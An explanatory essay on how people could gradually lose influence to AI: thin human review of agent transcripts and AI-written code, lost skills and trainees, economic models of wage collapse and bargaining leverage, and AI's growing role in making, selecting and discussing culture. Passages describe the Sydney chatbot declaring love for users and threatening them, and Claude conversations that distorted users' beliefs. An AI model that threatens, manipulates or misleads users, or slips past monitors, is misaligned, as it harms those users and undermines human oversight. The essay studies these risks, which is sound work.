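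According to Business Today, one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see roughly one in every one or two million by this route, though they may see others while supervising their own agents. Fifty cases a week might be plenty if the monitors work well, but we can't tell from the low number whether they do, because the agents could be behaving well or the monitors could be missing things.

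The code itself poses the same problem. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that this figure overstates the productivity gain. If engineers used to read all the code and read no faster now, they could check only an eighth of it. Human review has become the bottleneck at the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

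Anthropic responded by having Claude review proposed changes as well. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the extra reviewer was well worth having. But the company had too much AI work to check, and it dealt with this by delegating some of the checking to AI.

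### Why it is hard to go back

Reversing a bad decision to delegate is easy in the first few weeks, because the handlers at the imaginary insurer still know how to settle a claim and can ignore the drafts. Reversing it gets harder once the company has reorganised around the system.

Suppose the office now settles 1,600 claims a week, and a person would need half an hour for each. Going back to manual work would take 800 hours a week, or twenty full-time handlers. An office that has shrunk to a few reviewers can't find twenty experienced people quickly. Customers are also unlikely to wait three weeks for a payment that a rival insurer makes in a day. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* tells a similar story about an invented hammer manufacturer whose owner doesn't want to dismiss workers she has known for years, but does so after a competitor automates.

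Lost skills are another obstacle. Mitchell, an AI researcher at the software company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it and come to rely on the agents that took it over. If the agents then fail, there may be nobody left who can repair the damage.

One experiment, described by Armstrong and Shah, gives this worry limited support. It compared undergraduates who used ChatGPT for a task with others who used a search engine or only their memory. The ChatGPT users had much less brain activity during the task and remembered less of their own work afterwards. This is evidence that people may fail to learn from work they delegate. It is weaker evidence that an experienced professional will forget what she already knows, because the experiment compared groups of students and did not measure one person's unaided performance before and after months of using AI.

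Other evidence conflicts with this. Armstrong and Shah mention a study in which doctors who used generative AI took longer to assess patients but made better diagnoses. In their own research, they found no consistent effect on how much skill a job required. Some tools let novices do more, while others needed an expert to check the results. However, people can do better work with a tool and still do worse without it, and only their unaided work matters if someone has to take the task back.

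The effect on training may be more serious than forgetting. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, staff use AI to help assemble the documents regulators require before approving a medicine. Armstrong and Shah point out that an experienced employee can tell whether a draft is right, while a novice can't. But employees mostly gain that experience by writing such documents. A company that gives all the drafting to AI may save money on junior staff today but have nobody qualified to review the drafts in fifteen years. It might not notice the problem for most of that time, because the people it trained earlier would still be there.

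There are early signs of this in software, where the MIT researchers heard that companies had slowed hiring of junior engineers, but could not tell whether AI was already doing the juniors' work or employers merely expected it to. They also warn against blaming AI too quickly for every such decline. Customer service job advertisements, for instance, began to fall a year before ChatGPT came out.

Organisations also lose knowledge that was never written down. A financial company told the MIT researchers that its teams seemed to collaborate less as they used more generative AI. Someone who once had to ask three colleagues about a client now asks a chatbot. This is quicker, but she doesn't learn what her colleagues know or tell them what she is working on. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's account felt on good days that nothing they did mattered, because the automated work was better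 and faster. On days when everything broke, the employee said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Delegation can still be reversed. A government could order insurers to hire and train claims handlers again, and within a few years they would probably have enough. People can relearn skills they lost through neglect. Rivalry, forgetting and a lack of trainees all delay a correction and make it more expensive, but they could prevent it only if people had also lost the power to insist on it.

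### Giving away the work, keeping the influence

A driver who relies on satellite navigation may lose the ability to read a map, but she still chooses where the car goes. This kind of delegation preserves a person's influence because she sets the aim, can tell whether the system is working toward it, and can overrule it without serious loss. She loses that influence when any of these conditions no longer holds.

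By this standard, the claims handler might gain influence by delegating. If she can decide how the insurer should treat burst pipes and see the system apply her rule to 1,600 claims a week, she has more say over what customers receive than she did when she decided claims by hand. She has much less say if the rule emerged from the system's past decisions and she sees one claim in sixteen.

Even if one remaining reviewer supervised the system perfectly, the handlers the company no longer needs would have lost their leverage over the insurer. Someone who measures only the quality of human oversight will miss that loss.

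The MIT interviews show who drafts and who reviews, but not whether the reviewers could take the work back or whether the company would listen if they refused. Anthropic's index has the same limitation. Someone who supervises work that Claude "leads" would count towards the 26 per cent whether they were firmly in charge or approved whatever appeared on the screen.

One of Anthropic's experiments is more informative about the choice of aims. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had worked on it for a week and closed about 23 per cent of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. The agents closed 97 per cent, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and decided how to score the answers.

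People may not keep even that role for themselves. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best of April 2026. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, since Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen poorly. But if the trend continues, letting the model choose the next direction will start to look as sensible as letting it write the code.

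The closest thing to a direct measurement of lost influence is a study of private individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study counted someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions did not reflect their own values. An AI model filtered out conversations with little bearing on this, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

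Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds, in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,300 conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider a hundred million conversations a day a cautious figure for a popular chatbot. At that volume, there would be about 76,000 severe cases of possible reality distortion a day.

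About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people asked Claude dozens of times in one conversation what to write to a romantic partner, and appeared to send its answers word for word.

These mostly measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. The researchers found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and signs in 0.018 per cent that they had acted against their own values. Some of them regretted sending a message that Claude had written and said it didn't sound like them. The true rates may be higher, because people don't always tell the chatbot when they regret something.

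In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted or judged against their own values, and some of those users had noticed this and regretted it. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect changes in who was leaving ratings.

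People's approval at the time is therefore a poor test of whether they have kept their influence after delegating. This is true of both the claims manager who is pleased with her 97 per cent and someone who is happy with a well-written message. But the researchers studied single conversations, so they could not follow a person who delegated a little more each month. They also chose not to count lost skills as disempowerment unless people needed those skills to understand the world or act on their values, and they did not try to measure anyone's leverage over an employer or a government.

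Sharma and colleagues suggest how the private and economic problems might connect. Before people have to compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably have to compete with other people who use AI. If those people work faster because they accept whatever the system proposes, including its judgements about what matters, employers would prefer them to slower colleagues who think for themselves. More and more important work would then reflect values that nobody had chosen, even though it all still carried a person's name. The rates come from one week of consumer chats, so they can't show whether this is happening in offices, where the pressure to accept the AI's proposals is likely to be stronger.

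## How could people lose their economic leverage?

Economic leverage is the influence people have because others need their labour, spending, savings or taxes. The claims handlers at the imaginary insurer lost this influence once the company could settle claims without them, even if it treated them kindly.

### What people can withhold

Workers can strike, resign or work slowly. Customers can buy elsewhere, and savers can refuse to lend to a company or buy its shares. Taxpayers can't lawfully refuse to pay, but a government funded by taxes on their earnings still depends on them.

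For most households, spending, saving and tax all depend on wages. Suppose a household earns 50,000 a year from work and 5,000 from its savings. It pays 10,000 in tax, saves 5,000 and spends 40,000. If the wages stop, its income falls to 5,000 a year, and it will probably have to use up its savings to buy food. The household can still boycott a company, but it now spends too little for the boycott to have much effect. It also no longer adds to the savings that others can invest, and it pays almost no tax.

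Owning capital can replace wages as a source of leverage for people who own enough of it. A retired couple with a large share portfolio, for example, can go on spending, saving and paying tax without working. A family on state benefits also has money to spend, but the government can cut those benefits.

Leverage also depends on proportions. Even if they are rich and drink a lot of coffee, customers who buy only a hundredth of a company's coffee can't threaten it with a boycott the way customers who buy half of it can.

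The labour share is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues cite estimates that it has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. The official American figure has been less stable. It was 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, which Popular Information reports is the lowest since the series began in 1947.

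The seven-point gap between 52.8 and 60 doesn't measure how much workers have lost, because the official series covers only nonfarm businesses and leaves out government, so its level differs from estimates for the whole economy. The official series has itself fallen about 11 points since 2000, and the decline has continued. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series was 1.6 per cent lower in the third quarter than a year earlier.

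### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if profits rise faster. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would happen to wages if machines kept taking over tasks until they reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can.

They divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching an economics class, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the students' faces. Output requires all of these tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computation and then move on to harder ones.

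The model needs only a few symbols:

- *Y* is total output, and *A* is the general level of productivity.
- *K* is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, and *L* is the amount of labour.
- *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them).
- *σ* measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh assume it is below 1, and a value of one half keeps the algebra simple.
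- *w* is the wage for one unit of labour.

Firms spread their machines evenly over the tasks machines can do, so each of these tasks gets *K*/*Φ* units of capital. People cover the remaining tasks, each of which gets *L*/(1 − *Φ*) units of labour. When *σ* is one half, output is

*Y* = *A* ÷ [*Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²/*L*]

This is the same kind of average that gives a car's speed over a whole journey. Adding machines does little for output if human work is what limits it, just as driving faster on the motorway saves little time if most of the trip is on a slow road.

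In a competitive market, employers pay what one more unit of labour adds to output. Differentiating *Y* with respect to *L* gives the wage:

*w* = (1 − *Φ*)² × *Y*² ÷ (*A* × *L*²)

Automation raises *Y*, because people can concentrate on the work only they can do, and that pushes the wage up. But it also shrinks (1 − *Φ*), because the same people crowd into fewer tasks, and that pushes the wage down.

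The table shows the result for an invented economy with one unit of labour, ten units of capital and *A* equal to 1. The last column shows how much output would fall if half the workers went on strike and the rest spread themselves over all the human tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost in the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 48% |
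| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 39% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 28% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% | 10% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 5% |

When machines do 50 per cent of the tasks, each machine task has 20 units of capital and each human task has only 2 units of labour. Human work is the bottleneck, so employers pay well for it. When machines do 90 per cent, each machine task has about 11 units of capital and each human task has 10 units of labour, so labour is hardly scarcer than machinery. The wage has fallen by about three quarters from its peak, while output has grown by half.

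Wages reach their lowest level before machines can do everything, when *Φ* equals *K*/(*K* + *L*), or 91 per cent in the example. Beyond that point there are more than enough people for the remaining human tasks, so some work on tasks that machines can also do. An extra worker is then worth the same as an extra unit of capital, and both earn *A*. When Korinek and Suh made the tasks even harder to substitute, wages climbed until machines could do about 80 per cent of the work, then fell by about 85 per cent.

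Investment can delay the fall in wages. If the invented economy had 100 units of capital instead of 10 by the time machines could do 90 per cent of tasks, the wage would be about 30 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do every task, the wage is *A* however much capital there is.

They simulated four versions of the race. In one, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks are always left for humans. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it indefinitely. In another, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before then, while growth eventually settles at 18 per cent a year. If machines need only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last version, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult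 tasks. Wages collapse, but recover from about the ninth year as investment catches up.

The starting values in these simulations imply a wage of about 1.4, and the wage after a collapse is 0.5. Workers would end up with a little over a third of their original pay, even though the economy was growing much faster than before.

### The assumptions behind the collapse

The most important assumption is that machines can eventually do every task. If difficult tasks never run out, and machines don't reach them too quickly, wages can rise forever. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* also argues that "weak links", the parts of the work that machines can't do, are likely to slow the gains from AI. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive, because people still have to do the parts that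 computers can't. In the model, workers do well as long as these weak links last.

New kinds of jobs protected wages after earlier inventions, but they don't here because Korinek and Suh treat a new occupation as a new combination of old tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for instance, combines deciding what you want, typing, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. Anyone who thinks people will keep inventing tasks that no machine can do has reason to reject this assumption, and most of the pessimism with it.

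Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. A shortage of land or minerals would hurt wages, because it limits how much capital the economy can build up. When Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a tenth of national income in their model, wages peaked after about 10 years, even in the scenario where they had otherwise risen forever.

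The model has no unions, minimum wages or dominant employers. Its single household receives all wages and profits. Because this household owns the machines, it gets much richer when wages collapse. The wage path therefore shows how much labour is worth but doesn't show who would become poor.

### The same pay in a much bigger economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is less pessimistic about pay. He is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. In his model, the scarce resource is compute (computing capacity), which grows without limit.

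He divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food. Supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, is valuable, but growth does not depend on having more of it. Once AGI exists and compute is plentiful, firms automate all the bottleneck work. They may leave some supplementary work to people because the compute to automate it would cost more than the workers.

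In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *cH*)

Here *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the compute needed to do one worker's job, and *A* is now the output from one unit of compute. Employing someone saves *c* units of compute, so that person earns *A* × *c*. Workers still have something useful to do because of comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain by doing what they are relatively best at, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace them.

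Suppose *A* is 1, all the workers together are worth 60 units of compute, and there are 40 units of actual compute. Output is 100, wages total 60, and the labour share is 60 per cent. If compute then grows to 940 units, output rises to 1,000 while wages still total 60, so the labour share falls to 6 per cent. Nobody has taken a pay cut, but workers' share of total spending power is a tenth of what it was.

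Whether that matters to them depends on what they want to buy. Food and clothes may cost the same as before. But suppose the amount of land is fixed and everyone spends a tenth of their income on it. At first workers spend 6 of the total 10, so they get 60 per cent of the land. Afterwards they still spend 6, but the total is 100, so they get 6 per cent. Their relative loss of income has become an absolute loss of land, which matters to anyone who needs somewhere to live. Workers who also own shares in the computing companies would lose less.

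Workers have also lost leverage, because if half of them stopped working, output would drop only from 1,000 to 970. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below what they were before AGI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. He admits that this argument fails if the zone must compete with AI companies for other scarce resources, such as land or energy. He expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

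This differs from the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines already doing 61 per cent of tasks, when human work is scarce and well paid. In the table above, the wage also starts and ends at 1, but a worker who had been earning 4.7 would still lose most of their pay.

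Restrepo finds that if compute is the main constraint, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout the transition. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each advance can suddenly cut the pay of the people whose work it automates. People whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn very high wages, and for a while they would have more leverage than anyone else.

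### When young workers can't afford to save

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes a worse outcome, in which better technology eventually makes the whole economy poorer. In its model, people work when they are young, live on their savings when they are old, and leave nothing to their children. Firms make goods from capital and computer code, while people provide services that machines can't. High-tech workers can either write code or provide services.

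The stock of code grows according to

*C*ₜ = *δC*ₜ₋₁ + *zN*

*C*ₜ is the stock of code available to generation *t*, *δ* is the fraction of old code that still works, *N* is the number of coders and *z* is how much each of them writes. Suppose each generation writes 10 units of code. If none survives to the next generation, the stock is always 10 and the young write all of it. If 70 per cent survives, the stock grows towards 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33, and the share written by the young falls towards 30 per cent.

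Benzell and colleagues simulate a sudden rise in *δ*, caused by something like the silicon chip. At first everyone does well. Code that lasts longer is worth more, so coders earn more and some service workers become coders. The remaining service workers face less competition, so they earn more too. Young people save part of their higher pay, which funds new machinery.

As old code accumulates, later coders have to compete with programs that still work and no longer cost anything to write. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff compares this to competing with the dead. Wages fall, so the young save less, and the old spend their capital before they die. If the stock of machinery shrinks enough, the economy produces less than it did before the technology improved, and later generations are worse off than they would have been without the improvement.

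This decline can happen only under certain conditions. It is less likely if young people save a lot, or if firms can easily use software in place of machinery. It would not happen if parents cared enough about their descendants to share the gains with them, because a shortage of capital would then raise interest rates and prompt more saving. Benzell and colleagues think there is very strong evidence that parents are not this generous. They also find that well-designed redistribution can prevent the decline, and that weak intellectual property protection can make it more likely when code is easy to copy.

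In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found similar conditions in a related model of the same problem. In some versions, small improvements in robots left later generations worse off, but large ones left them better off.

The assumed durability of code is also doubtful. Some of the *Robots Are Us* simulations assume that 70 per cent of code survives for 30 to 40 years, so a company replaces only about 1 per cent of it a year. Benzell and colleagues concede that nobody knows the real rate. Some programs for old nuclear reactors have lasted over 50 years, but American tax rules let companies write off software in 3 to 15 years. Kotlikoff says that one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural.

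This model does describe a loss of leverage that the other two leave out. If young people own nothing, falling wages reduce their ability to invest, which doesn't happen when a single household owns everything. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas treats this shortage of capital as separate from a collapse in demand, in which most people can't afford what firms produce.

### What the 2026 figures show

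American workers' share of output is falling. Fortune (2026) reported 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, then a record low, and the figure was a percentage point lower three quarters later. According to Quartz (2026), output per hour in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.8 per cent higher than a year before, while hourly pay after inflation fell by 1.4 per cent in the quarter. Workers would also produce more for less pay past the peak of Korinek and Suh's wage curve.

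But many other causes could produce the same figures, and the decline started long before companies could buy generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the recent fall mostly came before AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). He points to a decade of ordinary automation, investment in equipment, and companies that hired too many people after the pandemic and then cut back. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* puts more blame on politics, including an immigration crackdown, corporate tax cuts and anti-union policies.

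There is also little sign of a technological boom. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Luck) cites a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that excludes gains from working existing staff and equipment harder. This measure grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so AI is unlikely to have transformed production by then. AI could still have replaced some workers, because replacing staff with software that is only slightly cheaper barely raises productivity.

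*Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, by Fornaro and Wolf, cites studies from 2026 in which firms that adopted AI became more productive but replaced workers with capital, and the labour share fell. These results are early, and an effect inside the first firms to adopt AI may not explain much of a change in the national labour share.

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the national unemployment rate of 4.4 per cent in February 2026 was not alarming. But a gap confined to young people in exposed jobs can develop without changing the national rate much.

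AI is a plausible cause of the gap, because beginners often do the routine drafting and checking that language models do well. The overstaffing Daco mentions might also explain part of it, because a company that stops hiring keeps most of its existing staff and turns away people looking for their first job. To blame AI with confidence, researchers would need to show that companies that adopted it cut more junior jobs than similar companies that didn't.

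### Why job figures can miss a loss of leverage

Workers can lose leverage without losing their jobs. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, a paper in an American Economic Association journal, argues that the mere threat of automation weakens workers in wage negotiations. Suppose a technician earns her employer 300 a day, and a machine that could replace her costs 500 a day. The employer might pay her up to 300 to keep her. If the machine's price falls to 200, the most she can get is 200. The employer may never buy the machine, and she may work there until she retires, so the employment figures would not show her loss of leverage.

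Jobs can also disappear while the remaining workers gain leverage. A software company that stops training juniors may, for a few years, depend more than ever on its experienced engineers, who can ask for higher pay because no juniors are learning to replace them. The Stanford figures show that companies need fewer beginners in exposed occupations, but they don't measure how much those companies depend on their other workers.

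The labour share is a better guide to leverage, because it partly reflects the results of bargaining. But it also falls when companies face less competition and raise their prices, or when industries that employ few people grow faster than the rest. And it measures the price of labour rather than the need for it, so workers can lose leverage even while their pay rises. In the table above, wages rise by about 40 per cent as machines go from doing 50 per cent of tasks to 70 per cent, yet the damage a strike could do falls from 48 per cent of output to 39 per cent.

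Strikes and resignations would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could measure how much output a company loses when its staff stop working, how long it takes to replace someone who leaves, and whether employers concede less to workers whose tasks AI can do. If call-centre workers went on strike for a week and hardly any callers noticed, that would show the workers had lost leverage, even if they all returned to their jobs afterwards.

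## How could culture stop serving people?

Whether call-centre workers go on strike depends on what they think of their pay, their employer and one another. They learned most of these views from parents, friends, newspapers, songs and films. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean all of this, including beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. If culture drifted away from people's interests, people might still have some leverage over companies and governments but no longer want to use it.

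### What kept harmful ideas in check

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed an account of culture modelled on biological evolution. A cultural variant is an idea, practice, value or work that spreads when people copy it. Some variants, such as good recipes and fair ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting people. A chain letter does nothing for its readers, but some still send it on because they fear the bad luck it threatens if they break the chain.

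A cultural variant can therefore spread without benefiting people. But it has always needed living people to carry it, which has limited how much harm it could do. In a hypothetical example, a sect forbids medicine, and for every 100 members it gains 20 converts a year and loses 30 members who die or leave. The sect shrinks by a tenth each year, so after ten years it has about 35 members for every 100 it started with.

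Now suppose that AI accounts on social media convert another 40 people a year, regardless of how many members die. The sect grows until it has 400 members. At that size it loses 120 members a year and gains 120, so the belief can persist for as long as there are outsiders to convert, even though it is as deadly as before.

The harm has a different limit, because somebody still has to pay for the computers that run those accounts. The belief lasts as long as anyone finds it profitable or politically useful to spread, even if that person neither believes it nor suffers from it.

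The old limit on harmful culture was never very strict. A community can do terrible things for generations before it fails in competition with others. Kulveit and colleagues describe this protection as far from perfect and don't estimate how much harm it prevented. People have also steered culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and rules about what publishers may print.

Earlier inventions such as the printing press changed how culture spread, but people still decided what to print. An AI system can write a story, choose which stories to recommend and discuss them with readers. Kulveit and colleagues expect two effects. First, cultural variants might succeed because they are easy for AI systems to interpret and reproduce, whether or not people benefit. Second, culture might change faster. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds, and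 they may have much less time to learn about the next hazard. Faster change could do harm even if people's tastes still determined what succeeded, because AI systems could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory to find the most compelling one.

### The chatbot called Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes called itself Sydney during long conversations, declared its love for users or threatened them. Microsoft had not programmed this persona. Users enjoyed provoking it and posted the results, and newspapers ran stories about it. All this text then became part of the data that developers use to train new models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a later model from a different company, readily behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this.

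The persona had passed from a model to the public and back into the training data, and it reached the news within weeks. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) treats this as a small example of a larger process in which AI systems displace people from making, choosing, passing on and arguing about culture. Eventually, culture no longer serves people, and they can't tell that anything has happened.

Sydney is limited evidence for such a large claim. People copied the persona at almost every stage because they found it funny or alarming, although Sahoo writes that the training loop spread it and humans did not. The ease of reviving Sydney doesn't prove much either, since a model that can imitate Sherlock Holmes when asked can presumably imitate any other character it has read about. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the actual harm was small. The companies also had good commercial reasons to suppress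 a chatbot that threatened customers, so a more flattering persona might have lasted longer.

### Who makes it

Sahoo divides human displacement into three parts: production, selection and participation. Production is the easiest to measure. If AI systems make songs, articles and pictures more cheaply than people can, and tailor them to each customer, human artists and writers may lose their income and audience.

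AI systems already produce a great deal of text on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed more than five million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. They used software that recognises the style of language models, and estimated its error rate partly from pages written before such models were common. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

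The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found strong signs of AI authorship on only about 10 per cent of pages in July. Pew examined pages in English, for which Visokay and colleagues' estimate is even higher, at 33 per cent. Pew reported what a single detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for their mistakes. A threefold disagreement about the same language in the same summer suggests that all these figures are rough. They also don't distinguish pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished from pages that nobody has ever read.

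The marketing firm Graphite found that the share of new articles written mainly by AI had stayed near 50 per cent for five quarters, up to the start of 2026. AI's share of all pages online can still rise as new pages are added to the older ones that people wrote. The share is lower in newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, and a detector flagged 9.1 per cent of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. Of 200 flagged articles checked by hand, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

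Music has changed fastest. The streaming service Deezer received 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026 and nearly 90,000 a day in June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. On peak days, these tracks made up more than half of the service's new uploads.

Very few people listen to AI music. AI tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, according to the company's own figures in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer also found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, mostly because people uploaded tracks and faked an audience to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI music makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of Deezer's streams.

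The same gap between what AI systems produce and what reaches people appears elsewhere.

| Medium | AI share of what is available | AI share of what people are likely to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer | Over 50% of new tracks on peak days | 1–3% of streams |
| Articles (Graphite) | About 50% of new articles | 14% of top-ranking Google results |
| Web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | 27.5% on the least-linked sites | 11.6% on the most-linked sites |

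The Google figure comes from eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*, which reports a separate Graphite study. Sahoo proposes measuring production by the attention people give it rather than by output, and this seems right. By that standard, at least 97 per cent of music on Deezer is still made by humans.

However, some of it reaches people without their knowledge. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of people who use streaming services think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent brought at least one such track with them. The two figures describe different groups of people, and one track in a library of thousands does not amount to a cultural takeover. Deezer sells its detection software, so it benefits if listeners worry about this.

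### Who chooses it

Selection displacement means that AI systems decide which works and ideas reach people. Most of the reassuring numbers in the table depend on selection. Deezer's listeners hear little AI music partly because the company keeps it out of recommendations and editors' playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. Google ranks AI-written articles low, and Graphite suspects that this is why publishers stopped increasing their output of them. A streaming service that wanted to avoid paying royalties could quickly adopt the opposite policy to Deezer's and promote AI music. Its listeners might not notice, since 97 per cent of people in the blind test in Deezer's 2025 survey couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one.

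The amount of material matters less than who controls which of it people see. Recommendation software has made much of that selection for years, and chatbots are now making more of it. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of American adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Someone who reads only the summary lets a model choose which pages to mention.

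A model might make that choice differently from a person. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit (2025), gave language models pairs of consumer products, academic papers and films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description, and did so more often than a small group of human raters. If shopping assistants behave this way, a potter who describes her own bowls will lose sales to one who lets a chatbot do it, and before long both will use the chatbot. People would still make the bowls, but they would tailor the descriptions to language models.

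Evidence from outside the laboratory is less worrying. Graphite found that 18 per cent of the articles that ChatGPT, Perplexity and similar assistants drew on were AI-generated. If about half of new articles are AI-generated, a strong preference for them should push that figure well above 50 per cent. The bias could still exist but be masked, because the assistants may inherit the preferences of the search engines they use or favour older or better-known sites. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested are also now several generations old.

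Sahoo goes further and treats it as established that recommendation software has already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The support cited is an essay and a book, both from 2014, so neither is evidence of what happened in the following decade. Software that selects for attention plainly affects what people see. It is harder to tell how much it changes what they believe, and experiments on persuasion provide better evidence of that.

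### Who people talk to

People also form their values by talking to friends, teachers, colleagues and opponents. In participation displacement, AI systems take over these roles. Sahoo considers it the most profound of the three, because the experience of living with one another ties people's values to their lives, and a chatbot has no such experience to draw on.

Whether that matters depends partly on how much a conversation with an AI can change someone's mind. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

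The human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to research them beforehand. The AI still changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did.

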